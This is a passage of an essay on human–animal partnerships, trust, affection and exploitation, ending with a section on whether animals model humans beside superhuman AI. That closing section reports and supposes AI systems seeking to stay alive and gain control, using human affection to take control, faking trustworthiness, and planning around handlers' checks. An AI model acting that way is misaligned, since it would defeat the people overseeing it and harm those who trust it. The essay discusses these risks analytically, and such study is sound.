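Whether this is exploitation depends on whether the bird would have been better off not guiding. Hathaway reports that the birds usually find some scraps even after the Hadza hide or destroy honeycomb. Honeyguides otherwise live on insects, according to *Safeguarding human–wildlife cooperation*, so a bird that got too little wax could stop guiding people. Many birds still guide the Hadza, which suggests that guiding benefits them on average. This is not conclusive, because the birds may inherit a tendency to guide that persists for a while even where it no longer benefits them.

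The bird's best protection is that hunters rarely want the wax it eats. Only one person in Laltaika's interviews mentioned taking wax for their own use. Hunters also have to open the nest to reach the honey, so even a hunter who cares nothing for the bird will usually leave it some food.

Hunters in Eswatini, in southern Africa, treat the bird differently. *Recreational honey-hunting with honeyguides in the Kingdom of Eswatini* (Nhlabatsi, Dlamini and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 77 people who had followed honeyguides, all of whom said they left the bird a reward. Some sing to the bird, flatter it or plead with it as they follow it. Four admitted that they had occasionally hidden wax, two of them for fun. Asked what would happen if a hunter left nothing, 79 per cent said the bird would retaliate, most often by leading someone to a snake.

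In *To Bees or Not to Bees*, Lloyd-Jones, Muamedi and Spottiswoode (2025) looked for evidence of such revenge in Niassa. Of the 108 hunts in 2018 that reached a clear destination, honeyguides led people to snakes in three and to a dead mammal in one. This did not happen in hundreds of other hunts before and after that year. These incidents were no more common after hunters had left a nest unopened and the bird unrewarded, but that comparison used only 11 hunts, and the researchers could not be sure that the same bird was involved each time. They think the birds probably misremembered where a bees' nest was.

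The birds probably never carry out this punishment, but the belief may still help them, because people who fear a snake will leave some wax. Two hunters in Eswatini suspected that adults teach boys the story so that they will leave wax.

The Hadza and the hunters in Eswatini expect opposite things from an unrewarded bird. Village elders quoted in the Sierra Club's *The Last Human-Wild Collaborators* hold a third view, that withholding honeycomb makes the birds less likely to cooperate later. It is unclear who is right, but generosity may matter less than people think. In Niassa, large wax rewards mostly feed honeyguides that did not guide, according to *Guides and cheats*. The guiding bird is seven times more likely to arrive first, which gives it the best chance of eating the fresh white wax that honeyguides prefer, so guiding may remain worthwhile whatever the hunter intends.

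### Fishing with dolphins

At Laguna in southern Brazil, people have fished for mullet with wild bottlenose dolphins for more than a century. The water is so murky that fishers standing at the edge of the canal cannot see the fish. Dolphins herd a school of mullet towards the fishers, who throw their nets when a dolphin gives a cue, usually a sudden deep dive.

In *Foraging synchrony drives resilience in human–dolphin mutualism*, Cantor, Farine and Daura-Jorge (2023) tracked fishers and dolphins with drones, underwater sonar and microphones. Fishers were about 17 times more likely to catch mullet when dolphins were there, and caught nearly four times as many. The 17-fold estimate is very imprecise, with a plausible range from about 4 to 300, but the benefit is clearly large.

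In 46 per cent of 2,805 interactions, a dolphin gave a cue and the fishers cast at the right time and place. These interactions produced 86 per cent of the 4,955 mullet caught. In the other interactions, the fishers cast too late or too far away, cast without a cue, or did not cast at all.

In *Synchronous human–dolphin foraging increases fishing success despite prey unpredictability*, Machado, Daura-Jorge and colleagues (2026) tested whether well-timed casts are simply more common when there are more fish. They used sonar to count the mullet near the fishers over 14 days and found that good timing had 2.44 times as strong an effect on the catch as the number of mullet did.

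The dolphins' gain is harder to establish. After well-timed casts, they stayed underwater longer and made more of the rapid clicks they use to home in on prey. Underwater images also showed dolphins taking mullet from the nets, but neither study measured how much the dolphins ate.

Cantor and colleagues found that dolphins that fished with people, regularly or occasionally, had about 13 per cent higher survival than those that did not, probably because they kept away from other people's nets. Illegal nets elsewhere in the lagoon are a major cause of dolphin deaths, and non-cooperative dolphins were 3.3 times as likely to get caught in fishing gear as cooperative ones. The comparison covered only 65 dolphins, and healthier animals may have been more likely to cooperate. If the explanation is right, the greatest benefit the fishers provide is keeping the dolphins busy in a safer place, which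 they can do without intending to protect them.

### When the stronger partner should keep cooperating

Honey-hunters and fishers both want their animal partners to come back. A calculation shows when this is enough to stop a self-interested person from betraying an animal. Suppose the person gets R from each round of cooperation, T from a single betrayal, and P from each later round, after the animal has left, with T > R > P. Let d be the weight the person gives to the next round compared with the present one. The value of d is lower if the person is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round.

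Cooperating in every round is worth

R + dR + d²R + … = R / (1 − d)

Betraying the animal now is worth

T + dP / (1 − d)

Cooperation is at least as good if

d ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

If R = 3, T = 10 and P = 1, then d must be at least 7/9, or about 0.78. If d reflects only the chance of another round, the partnership has to last at least 4.5 rounds on average, including the current one, for cooperation to be worthwhile.

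P is the person's outside option, meaning what they would get per round if the relationship ended. If P rises from 1 to 2.9, the weight on the future, d, must be at least 7/7.1, or about 0.99, and the partnership has to last 71 rounds on average. The animal is as useful as before and betraying it brings no more than before, but the person now loses only 0.1 per round when the animal leaves. An animal protected only by its usefulness therefore loses that protection as it becomes replaceable. Once P reaches R, no value of d below 1 is enough.

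The calculation assumes that a betrayed animal notices and leaves for good. If it stays, or if another animal takes its place, the person's later payoff is close to R, so they lose almost nothing by betraying it. A single honeyguide therefore has little power over a hunter where honeyguides are common, as in Niassa. But the bird is safer when the hunter has no use for the wax, because T is then also close to R. With T = 3.1 and P = 2.9, the threshold falls to 0.5, so even an animal that is easy to replace can be fairly safe when the person has little to gain from betrayal.

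Lloyd-Jones (2022) notes that what protects a mutualism from exploitation commonly depends on whether the partners can live without each other. A honeyguide can live on insects, which limits how badly hunters can treat it before guiding is no longer worth the effort. A guide dog or a pet has no comparable alternative.

### What happens when people have other options

People can now get honey and sugar without following a honeyguide. Mongabay reports that the partnership remains strong in Niassa, unlike in areas where beekeeping is widespread. Among the people Laltaika interviewed who had noticed changes in honey-hunting, about 40 per cent of the Maasai and Ndorobo and 21 per cent of the Sonjo blamed the growth of beekeeping. None of the Hadza blamed it, and the hives in their area were derelict. This fits the idea that partnerships weaken as people's alternatives improve, but people also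 mentioned drought, grazing and the loss of trees. The Oman Observer reports that some nature parks prevent people from interacting with honeyguides.

Eswatini is an exception. It is Africa's third-largest producer of cane sugar, and most of its honey-hunters do not depend on selling honey. Many learned to hunt honey as boys while herding cattle, and still do it in their spare time. Of the honey-hunters interviewed, 74 per cent had been on a hunt in the year of their interview or the year before. If people followed honeyguides only for the food, the custom should have nearly disappeared there. Bought sugar doesn't replace the enjoyment of the hunt, so the outside option is worth less to someone who enjoys hunting than its price suggests.

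A person with a good alternative may also leave, without betraying anyone. A honeyguide then loses some wax, but the dolphins at Laguna could lose much more. They fished with people less often in years when the regional industrial fleet caught fewer mullet for its effort, which suggests that fish were scarcer. If the fishers give up, the dolphins will probably spend more time among the illegal nets, which are dangerous to them. Cantor and colleagues modelled a collapse in mullet numbers and predicted that the partnership would die out within 40 to 60 years. In their model it survived only if somebody gave the fishers an incentive to continue and the authorities also removed the nets.

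### Affection

Many pet owners take serious risks for a particular animal, even when the same calculation seems to give them little reason to help it. A pet dog often does no work and cannot easily leave, and its owner could get another from a shelter. The Fritz Institute, an American disaster-relief organisation, surveyed people in the parts of the United States hit by Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Of those who had not evacuated, 44 per cent said they had stayed at least partly because they did not want to leave their pets.

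Affection reduces what a person gains by betraying an animal. If a betrayal harms the animal by H and the person feels a share w of that harm, the betrayal is worth T − wH to the person instead of T. With T = 10, H = 20 and a payoff of R = 3 for cooperating, betrayal stops being tempting once w reaches 0.35. Affection can therefore protect an animal even when there will be no next round and the animal is easy to replace, which are situations where usefulness does not protect it.

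People may become fond of some animals partly because those animals look like babies. In 1943 the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz proposed that certain features of infants, such as a large head, big eyes and round cheeks, make adults want to care for them. *Baby schema in infant faces induces cuteness perception and motivation for caretaking in adults* (Glocker et al., 2009) tested this by altering photographs of babies. Adults rated the faces with stronger infant features as cuter and said they felt more inclined to look after them.

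The young of other species can trigger the same response. Chersini, Hall and Wynne (2018), in *Dog Pups' Attractiveness to Humans Peaks at Weaning Age*, showed 51 people photographs of puppies of three breeds at different ages. People rated the puppies most attractive at about six to eight weeks, roughly when street dogs stop nursing their young. A puppy at that age has the most to gain from a person who takes it in. But the study measured only ratings of photographs, and a puppy's proportions could look their best at that age by coincidence.

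### Eyebrows and purrs

Adult dogs can look more infant-like by raising their inner eyebrows, which makes their eyes seem larger. For *Evolution of facial muscle anatomy in dogs* (2019), Kaminski, Waller and colleagues dissected the heads of six dogs and four wolves. All the dogs had a distinct muscle for this movement, while the wolves had only a few scattered fibres in its place. The researchers also filmed 27 shelter dogs and 9 wolves as a stranger approached. The dogs raised their eyebrows more often, and only dogs made the strongest movements.

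Raising their eyebrows may also help dogs find homes. In *Paedomorphic facial expressions give dogs a selective advantage* (2013), Waller and colleagues reported that shelter dogs that did this more often were adopted sooner. The estimated wait was about 50 days for a dog that raised its eyebrows five times in two minutes and about 28 days for one that did so 15 times. These figures are rough because the study included only 27 dogs. Friendlier or more attentive dogs may also raise their eyebrows more, so adopters could have been responding to those traits instead.

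Kaminski and colleagues proposed that people's preference for this expression shaped the muscle during domestication. Later dissections make that less certain. In 2024 Heather Smith and colleagues found well-developed eyebrow muscles in an African wild dog, a species people never domesticated. In *Coyotes can do 'puppy dog eyes' too* (2024), Cunningham and colleagues reported finding the muscle in coyotes. Perhaps the common ancestor of these animals had it, and grey wolves lost it. People probably did not create the muscle, though they may still have favoured dogs that used it often.

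Cats seem to use sound in a similar way. *The cry embedded within the purr* (McComb et al., 2009) describes recordings of ten cats purring while they sought food from their owners and while they were content. The purrs for food contained an extra high-pitched component, similar in frequency to a baby's cry. Fifty people listened to the recordings at the same volume and judged these purrs more urgent and less pleasant. When the researchers removed only the high component, people found the purrs less urgent.

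McComb and colleagues suggest that cats learn to exaggerate this component when it gets results, perhaps most often in homes with one person and one cat. A purr like this gives the weaker partner some influence over the stronger one. The experiment did not test whether people actually feed such cats sooner, and an irritating sound could get a cat fed without making anyone fonder of it.

### Gaze and oxytocin

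Oxytocin is a hormone involved in birth, nursing and the bond between mothers and infants. *Oxytocin-gaze positive loop and the coevolution of human-dog bonds* (Nagasawa et al., 2015) proposed that dogs have come to bond with humans through the same hormone. When a dog gazes at its owner, the owner's oxytocin rises and the owner becomes more affectionate. This raises the dog's oxytocin, and the dog gazes more.

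The researchers tested this in two experiments. In the first, 30 owners spent half an hour with their dogs, and the researchers measured oxytocin in the owners' and dogs' urine before and after. It rose in the dogs that gazed at their owners longest, and in those dogs' owners. Hand-raised wolves rarely gazed at the people who had raised them, and neither the wolves nor the people showed a similar rise. In the second experiment, the researchers sprayed oxytocin or salt water into dogs' noses and let each dog into a room with its owner and two strangers. Female dogs given oxytocin gazed at their owners for longer, and the owners' oxytocin rose although they had received none. Male dogs did not respond this way.

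The first experiment cannot show that gazing caused the rise, because owners and dogs with a warmer relationship may both gaze more and have stronger hormonal responses. The second is better evidence, but the researchers had not predicted that the effect would appear only in females, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

Later findings are mixed. *The Role of Oxytocin in the Dog–Owner Relationship* (Marshall-Pescini et al., 2019) found no reliable rise in oxytocin in either dogs or owners after friendly contact. *Life experience rather than domestication accounts for dogs' increased oxytocin release during social contact with humans* (Wirobski et al., 2021) compared pet dogs with wolves and dogs that lived in packs at a research centre. Pet dogs had higher oxytocin after contact with their owners, but the pack dogs resembled the wolves. This suggests that a close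 relationship matters more than domestication, contrary to the evolutionary part of the original proposal.

Measurement is another problem, because oxytocin in urine may not reflect what happens in the brain, and different laboratory methods can give very different values. *Measuring oxytocin and vasopressin: bioassays, immunoassays and random numbers* (Leng and Sabatier, 2016) reviews these methods. Friendly contact probably does raise oxytocin in some people and dogs, but the evidence for the full loop still comes largely from one research group. There is much stronger evidence that people are attached to their dogs than that this loop explains the attachment.

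### What affection secures, and for whom

Affection can get an animal food, shelter and medical care long after it has stopped being useful, but affection does not ensure that the owner understands what the animal needs. In 2012 Packer and colleagues questioned owners of dogs with clear symptoms of a breathing disorder common in short-muzzled breeds, and 58 per cent said their dog had no breathing problem. Many of these breeds have the flat faces and large eyes that people find appealing, so the features that attract care can also cause suffering. Owners who care about their dogs can still harm them by mistaking laboured breathing for normal breathing.

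People also feel much less for some species than for others. Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre (2019), in *Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time*, showed about 3,500 people pairs of photographs of different organisms. They asked some people which organism they understood better emotionally, and others which they would save from death. On average, people favoured species more closely related to humans. A dog or an ape therefore starts with an advantage over a fish, regardless of how either behaves towards people.

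How people use an animal also affects whether they help it. Pigs are mammals with appealing young, but most people who keep pigs raise them for slaughter. American disaster policy made a similar distinction after Hurricane Katrina. In 2006 Congress required emergency plans to account for household pets and service animals. The Federal Emergency Management Agency then defined household pets to include dogs, cats, rabbits, rodents and turtles, and to exclude fish, most reptiles, racing animals and all farm animals, including horses.

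## When animals' trust is exploited

In *The Problems of Philosophy*, Bertrand Russell (1912) describes a chicken that expects food from the man who has fed it every day of its life, until he wrings its neck. Russell was asking whether past experience can justify expectations about the future. His chicken is also a weaker partner whose accurate memory of its keeper's behaviour does not protect it.

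### A perfect record

Under the rule for track records given earlier, an animal that has had n good results and no bad ones estimates the chance of another at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 100 feedings in 100 days, the chicken's estimate is

101/102 ≈ 0.99

The estimated probability that the farmer will feed the chicken was 1/2 before the first feeding and 11/12 after ten. It has risen every day since, so it is highest on the morning the farmer comes to kill the chicken.

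The same rule is less reassuring over longer periods. The chance of being fed on every one of the next m days is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which for another 100 days is 101/201, or about half. Even that is far too high if the farmer has already chosen a slaughter date within those 100 days.

The mistake is to treat every feeding as a test of the farmer's goodwill. Suppose there are two kinds of farmer. One keeps chickens as pets and never kills them, while the other raises them for meat and kills them on day 101. Both feed their chickens on each of the first 100 days. If b is the chance at the start that this farmer raises chickens for meat, the chance after 100 feedings is

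(b × 1) / (b × 1 + (1 − b) × 1) = b

The chicken has learned nothing from the feedings about which kind of farmer it has. If b is one half, the chicken's chance of dying on day 101 is also one half, not 1 in 102.

A perfect feeding record can even be a bad sign. Suppose the pet keeper is slightly forgetful and feeds the chicken on 99 per cent of days, while the meat farmer, who sells by weight, never misses a day. The pet keeper has only about a 37 per cent chance of feeding the chicken 100 days in a row. An unbroken 100-day record therefore raises the chance that the chicken belongs to the meat farmer from 50 to 73 per cent.

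A different kind of information might help the chicken where more feedings would not. In the same chapter, *On Induction*, Russell points out that a probability always depends on the data behind it. Someone who has seen only white swans can reasonably expect the next one to be white, but should be less confident after learning that colour varies a lot within many species. Similarly, a chicken that had seen the farmer kill last year's flock would have reason to worry. As long as feeding the chicken suits the farmer, the chicken's own experience includes no conflict between their interests, so it has no evidence of how he would act in one.

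### Gentle handling and lead animals

Farmers have good reason to win their animals' trust, since calm animals are easier to move. In The Vegan Society's *Betraying Animals*, the philosopher Steve Cooke accepts that gentle handling reduces suffering, but argues that it often replaces suffering with betrayal. He thinks people who try to improve welfare by building trust have largely ignored this problem.

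Gentle handling less clearly exploits trust in the sense used here, which compares the animal with a warier one in the same position. A cow that panics on the way to slaughter suffers more than a calm one but dies on the same day. Neither can escape, so the calm cow loses little by trusting its handlers. Cooke's objection can still stand, because a person may do wrong by encouraging trust they intend to betray, even if the animal is better off for it.

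Trust matters more when the animal could otherwise refuse to move or get away. Some stockyards kept a trained goat, called a Judas goat, to lead sheep to slaughter. The goat survived and went back for the next group. Conservation workers also use Judas goats to remove feral goats from islands. They put a radio collar on one goat, let it find others, shoot its companions and leave it alive to find more. In both cases the victims follow or accept another animal, so being wary of people would not be enough to save them.

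### Animals that never learned to fear people

According to *Not just 'super-predators'* (Zenth and Blumstein, 2026), wild animals' reactions to people generally reflect how people have treated them. In Iceland, rock ptarmigan from hunted populations fly off at a greater distance from people than those from unhunted populations, even outside the hunting season. In Japan, where religious beliefs have protected rock ptarmigan since ancient times, the birds let people come close. Japanese sika deer avoid open land and become more active at night where people hunt them, but they seek people out in Nara, where they have been protected for about 1,300 years and visitors feed them.

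Some island animals evolved without dangerous people to learn from. Galápagos marine iguanas lived for 5 to 15 million years without major danger from land predators, and they barely react to humans. They are capable of fear, since they defend themselves against the Galápagos hawk, one of their few native predators.

Ecuadorian law now protects the iguanas. The Falkland Islands wolf had no such protection when Charles Darwin visited in the 1830s. He wrote that gauchos killed these tame animals by luring them with meat in one hand and stabbing them with a knife in the other. The species died out about 40 years later. A population can become warier if its boldest members die first, but only if enough of the others survive to breed.

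### Wildlife that has become used to people

Researchers and guides in Kahuzi-Biega National Park, in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo, began getting gorillas used to people in 1970. The animals lived without major trouble for over two decades. In 1996, as war began, the military authorities ordered the park's rangers to disarm, and poachers gained free access to the area where tourists had watched gorillas.

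*Vulnerability of Habituated Grauer's Gorilla to Poaching in the Kahuzi-Biega National Park* (Kasereka, Muhigwa and colleagues, 2006) estimated how many habituated gorillas survived. Staff knew 59 in 1996 but could identify only 17 of them a few years later. The paper also reports interviews with 42 former poachers, who overwhelmingly said that habituated gorillas were easier to kill. These gorillas attacked and fled less and let the poachers come close.

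The exact difference in deaths is uncertain. Some of the missing gorillas may have joined families that nobody was monitoring, and the habituated families lived in the area the poachers overran. The former poachers were also working for the park when they were interviewed, which may have influenced their answers. But a gorilla that lets people approach would plausibly be at greater risk, and the poachers took advantage of trust that other people had spent years building.

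Bears in Japan's Shiretoko National Park face a similar problem, though no one deliberately exploits their trust. Fishermen in the remote Rusha area have not chased bears away for decades, and the bears now ignore people. *Maternal human habituation enhances sons' risk of human-caused mortality* (Shimozuru, Shirane and colleagues, 2020) used genetic samples to identify the mothers of bears that people had killed. It compared the young of highly habituated mothers in Rusha with those of mostly wary mothers in nearby parts of the park.

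| Animals | More used to people | Less used to people |
|---|---|---|
| Gorillas lost (Kasereka and colleagues) | 42 of 59 (71%) | 86 of 199 (43%) |
| Bears' sons killed by people at ages 1–4 (Shimozuru and colleagues) | 22 of 31 (71%) | 17 of 45 (38%) |
| Bears' daughters killed by people at ages 1–4 (Shimozuru and colleagues) | 0 of 31 | 3 of 45 (7%) |

Daughters tend to stay near where they were born, while sons travel 18 kilometres on average before settling. A young male from Rusha can therefore arrive in a town where people see a relaxed bear as a threat and kill it. The number of young born is an estimate, and Rusha is fairly close to one town, so the mothers' habituation may not explain the whole difference. If habituation explains most of it, the sons judged the fishermen correctly, but that judgement did not apply to the people they met later.

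Tourism might also make animals easier prey for other species. In *How Nature-Based Tourism Might Increase Prey Vulnerability to Predators*, Geffroy, Samia and colleagues (2015) proposed that animals become less fearful around visitors, while the visitors keep predators away (the "human shield" effect). Prey lose little by being less alert while visitors are present, but they could be in danger once the visitors leave. *Evolutionary dynamics in the Anthropocene*, which combines many earlier studies, supports the first part of this proposal. It found that any contact with humans quickly weakens defences against predators, although living in cities does so about three times more slowly than domestication.

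Fitzgerald and Stronza (2016) replied that there was no conclusive evidence that wild animals relax around predators because they are used to people. They noted that domestic animals that go wild soon recover their defences, and that tourism gives people a reason to protect wildlife from hunters. In their response, Geffroy and colleagues agreed that nobody had properly tested the idea in the wild. They cited an experiment in which pigeons that were bolder and more docile with people were also more likely to fall prey to raptors. Arlinghaus, Alós and colleagues (2016), in *Consumptive Tourism Causes Timidity, Rather Than Boldness, Syndromes*, added that tourists who hunt or fish make animals more timid.

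Later studies disagree about how common human shields are. *Non‐exploitative human disturbance provides shelter for prey from predator* found support for one in an area where hunting is restricted, although the study was short and small. Granados, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Mammalian predator and prey responses to recreation and land use*, found only limited support. In *Breaking the human shield*, researchers played recordings of human voices in an African reserve. Hyenas avoided those places by day, and their prey moved in. The researchers warn that hyenas may also get used to people, and the shield could then fail even while people are still there. The evidence that habituation exposes animals to hunters is much stronger than the evidence that it exposes them to other predators.

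### Did domestication pay the animals?

Defenders of farming sometimes argue that animals gained from domestication even though people kill them. Stephen Budiansky made this case in *The Covenant of the Wild*, and *The Idea of the Domesticated Animal Contract* (Palmer, 1997) examines it in detail. In Budiansky's account, wild animals chose to live near people for food and protection, and gave up some of their defences in return. Many wild species have since died out while domestic ones have flourished. He accepts that people break the bargain if they leave animals with less shelter or protection than they would have had in the wild.

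Domestic animals have multiplied. *The global biomass of wild mammals* (2023) estimates that the world's livestock weigh about 630 million tonnes, roughly 30 times as much as all wild land mammals. According to the Prindle Institute, about 9 billion chickens are slaughtered each year to feed Americans alone, and another half billion die before slaughter.

These numbers measure how many animals people breed, not how well the animals live. About one in 19 of those chickens dies before its planned slaughter. Life in the wild is a low standard for comparison, because many wild animals die young from hunger, disease or predation. A sheep with a good shepherd may well be better off than a wild one, but that is much harder to say of a chicken that lives in a crowded shed and dies before it is two months old.

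The philosopher Nick Zangwill goes further and argues that people have a duty to eat meat, because farm animals exist only because people eat them, and those with good lives benefit from this practice. Abolitionist Approach (2022), an animal rights website, dismisses this as clever people reasoning badly because they like the taste of meat. But Zangwill could be right whatever his motives. A better objection is that bringing a creature into existence does not entitle anyone to use it as they please, just as having children does not give parents that right over them.

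Palmer mainly questions whether there was a bargain at all. In political philosophy, a social contract is an agreement in which free and equal people give up some liberty and gain protection. Domestic animals have given up liberty and often gained protection, but they could not understand the terms or agree to them, and they never had equal power. One possible reply is tacit consent, the idea that anyone who accepts a society's benefits has agreed to its rules. Palmer notes that this idea is controversial even for humans. It is especially implausible when applied to many generations of animals, since a wolf that took scraps from a camp did not agree to how people would breed its descendants.

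Animals also have no way to end the arrangement. Thomas Hobbes, whose social contract gives the ruler almost unlimited power, still allowed people to disobey if the ruler ordered their death, because they had submitted in order to stay alive. A bullock at a slaughterhouse has no such option. The first animals to approach human settlements could leave if people treated them badly, but breeding may have left many of their descendants unable to survive in the wild, which would have let people treat them worse without losing them.

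In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue instead that because people brought domestic animals into human society and bred them to depend on it, people owe them membership in that society, with rights similar to those of citizens. Palmer warns that the language of contracts can make domination look legitimate. Budiansky's account plausibly describes how some animals first came to live near people, but that history is a poor guide to what people owe them now.

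### Dogs' uneven treatment

Dogs have arguably gained more from domestication than most animals, but how people treat them varies widely. In *Function predicts how people treat their dogs in a global sample*, Chira, Kirby and colleagues (2023) searched anthropologists' descriptions of 124 societies. They recorded which jobs dogs did and whether people cared for them, mistreated them or treated them like persons, for example by naming or mourning them. In societies where dogs had more jobs, people were more likely to care for them and treat them like persons, and less likely to mistreat them.

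How societies treated their dogs varied with the dogs' jobs. Societies with herding dogs were more likely to care for their dogs. Those with hunting dogs were more likely to treat dogs like persons, but no more likely to care for them. The Warao of South America, for instance, underfed their dogs because they preferred to hunt with hungry ones, much as the Hadza keep honeyguides hungry. Societies that used dogs to guard property were less likely to mistreat them. This surprised the researchers, who suggest that watchdogs need little upkeep and have fewer chances to make mistakes that people would punish.

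Care and mistreatment often went together, occurring in 32 of the 77 societies with complete information. Chira and colleagues suggest that people give dogs enough care to do their work and then try to provide as little else as possible. The data record only whether a practice occurred in a society, not how often or to which dogs, so some of these societies may have pampered one kind of dog and neglected another. The Mutair, for example, fed their salukis well and let them sleep indoors, but kept watchdogs outside with little food.

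Breeding for looks can harm a dog before it trusts anyone. In flat-faced dogs, people have shortened the skull more than the soft tissue inside it, so the tissue can block the airway and cause breathing problems. This is not exploitation in the narrow sense, because nobody uses the dog's trust against it.

Dogs without owners are at greater risk from the authorities. Chira and colleagues counted regular culls as mistreatment. In 2024 Turkey passed a law that requires local authorities to round up stray dogs and allows them to kill those that are aggressive or incurably ill. A friendly stray is probably easier to catch than a wary one, so a dog that has learned to take food from people may be among the first taken.

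### Protection from outside

Third parties can protect animals whose keepers have little reason to. In the earlier calculation, a person gains T by betraying an animal and R by cooperating. If a law imposes a fine F that offenders pay with probability p, betrayal is worth T − pF. With T = 10, R = 3 and no future rounds, a fine of 20 removes the temptation only if at least 35 per cent of offenders pay it. If inspectors catch one offender in 20, the fine has to be at least 140.

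Events at Kahuzi-Biega suggest that gorillas' safety depends heavily on enforcement. When Kasereka and colleagues asked the former poachers what had made it hard to kill a gorilla, 39 of the 42 mentioned fear of being in the park, more than mentioned the gorilla's aggression. Most of the killing took place while the rangers were unarmed. The researchers report no killings in the tourist area after the rangers got their weapons back in May 2000, although they also mention a massacre of one gorilla family in 2004. WCS's *Targeted patrols by park rangers are a lifeline for Grauer's gorillas* reports that gorilla numbers are growing where rangers patrol often and falling in the park's lowlands. Rangers may patrol more where it is safer, which would explain some of this difference.

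Hobbes thought that agreements were worthless unless someone had the power to enforce them. Animals depend on humans both to make the rules and to enforce them. They cannot vote, report an offence or bring a case to court, and Benz-Schwarzburg and colleagues note that the law defines even companion animals as property. Humans also decide which animals the rules cover. Most American states ban dog fighting, which few people defend. The federal law on humane slaughter covers cattle, pigs and sheep, but the government does not apply it to chickens, which make up the great majority of the land animals that Americans eat.

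## Whether animals are a fair model for humans beside superhuman AI

Animals have almost no say in how people treat them, and some AI researchers fear that humans will end up in the same position with superhuman AI, meaning AI that surpasses the people overseeing it in the tasks that matter. Others use animals to argue that a weaker partner can do well. Some comparisons liken the human to a baby or an ant beside a more intelligent AI, while others liken the AI to a dog that people breed, train or handle.

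### The mother and her baby

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, expects intelligent AI systems to try to stay alive and gain more control. At a conference in August 2025, he said developers should give them "maternal instincts" instead of trying to dominate them. He argued that a mother controlled by her baby is "the only model we have" of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He repeated the idea in Toronto in 2026, saying that AI systems should care more about people than about themselves, and called this "the best I can do here, so far" (BetaKit, *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother*).

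In the earlier calculation, affection reduced the value of a betrayal from T to T − wH, where w is the weight the stronger partner gives to the weaker one's harm, H. Hinton wants w to be above 1. An AI with that weighting would have no reason to do anything that harmed people more than it benefited the AI, even if people were no longer useful to it.

But w multiplies only the harm that the stronger partner recognises, so affection did not help the flat-faced dogs whose owners thought their breathing was normal. Critics of Hinton's idea add that care can be controlling. Parents overrule their children for the children's own good and shape what they want. Children eventually grow up and make their own decisions, but humans cared for by a superhuman AI might stay in the baby's position forever.

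Babies also probably don't control their mothers. A baby can get fed by crying, much as a cat can by purring, but its mother decides where it lives and who looks after it. Babies didn't have to design maternal care, because natural selection favoured it when mothers who neglected their babies left fewer descendants. Developers would have to train an AI to care about humans in this way, and nobody knows how to do that reliably or how to distinguish real care from a good imitation.

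Hinton has argued that most caring AI systems would keep their maternal instinct because they would not want people to die. This is reasonable for deliberate changes, since a system that cared about people could foresee that it might harm them without the instinct. It does not cover accidental changes, such as side effects of further training. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Hinton himself questioned whether developers could make a protective disposition last in a system that can rewrite its own code.

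### AI in the dog's place

In Marginal Revolution's *The canine model of AGI* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen points out that dogs and babies already manipulate more intelligent beings. He notes that people buy dogs toys, clothes and advanced surgery. Friendly dogs did well because people helped them reproduce, while people tended to kill the nastier ones or keep them away from children. Cowen suggests that chatbots could spread in a similar way, as people recommend and buy the ones that please them most, and that both sides may gain.

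In this analogy, the AI is the dog and people decide which dogs breed, so the analogy is reassuring only while people keep that kind of control over AI. An AI could also please people without benefiting them. A dog cannot use its owner's affection to take over the household, but an AI that plans further ahead than its owner might use that affection to take control.

The comparison is less attractive if humans become the pets. Cowen mentions that people have spayed many dogs. A well-loved dog does not choose whether to have puppies, where to live or when a vet will put it down. Some people who want to halt AI development see a life like this as the best outcome they could expect from superhuman AI, and do not think it is worth the risk of extinction.

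In *Domination Versus Domestication*, the psychologist Gary Klein (2015) also hoped that AI could become more like a dog. He suggested that people might avoid a struggle for domination by domesticating AI as they had domesticated wolves, though he expected this to be much harder than making AI more powerful. His example was a navigation system that tells a driver to turn left when that seems wrong. If the driver doubtfully asked "Left?", a friend reading a map could explain the route, but the navigation system could not. Klein thought that trusting a collaborator also requires believing that they wish us well, admit their mistakes and make choices similar to ours when values conflict.

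Chatbots can now answer the driver's question, but a fluent explanation may not describe how the system reached its answer. Klein also wrote that AI would have to judge which actions make it appear trustworthy to people. A system that was very good at this could appear trustworthy without being so. Belyaev, too, could select his foxes only for the behaviour he saw, but a fox was unlikely to fake calm to pass the test.

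Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, uses the comparison with dogs to give practical advice, mainly to soldiers. He proposes that people who work with opaque autonomous AI think of themselves as handlers, not users. A dog handler cannot see into the dog's mind, but learns from experience when it is likely to misbehave. Pet owners often trust their own animals more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about why animals act as they do. Wood concludes that trust depends more on familiarity than on transparency.

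He therefore wants handlers to take part in training the AI, try to trick or break it, and help investigate its failures. They would also be responsible for what it does, just as a dog handler is responsible for deciding when to take off the muzzle.

Wood accepts that AI differs from dogs in important ways. A frightened dog makes a mistake in one place, while a fault in networked software can affect many machines at once. AI errors can come from bad or deliberately corrupted training data, so handlers have to look for different warning signs. It is also unclear whether an AI can be sincere. People may still become too attached to machines. Wood cites a soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot.

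Making someone clearly responsible seems useful, but professional detection dog teams often give false alerts, which is a reason to doubt that a handler's familiarity with the dog is enough. A developer can also update an AI system overnight and make much of its handler's experience out of date. Above all, a superhuman AI might plan around its handler's checks, which a dog does not do.

### Trading with ants

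When someone suggests that a powerful AI might trade with humans instead of killing them, a common reply is that people do not trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, asks why not. Ants could clean pipes, chase pests off crops or leave people's houses. Grace estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about two kilograms of food a day, and that about $5 of sugar a day might be enough to hire it. In return, the colony could probably keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean.

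People cannot force ants to do most of this work. Grace thinks people do not trade with ants for it because they cannot tell the ants what to do or what the ants would get in return. AI can communicate with people, so this obstacle would not apply.

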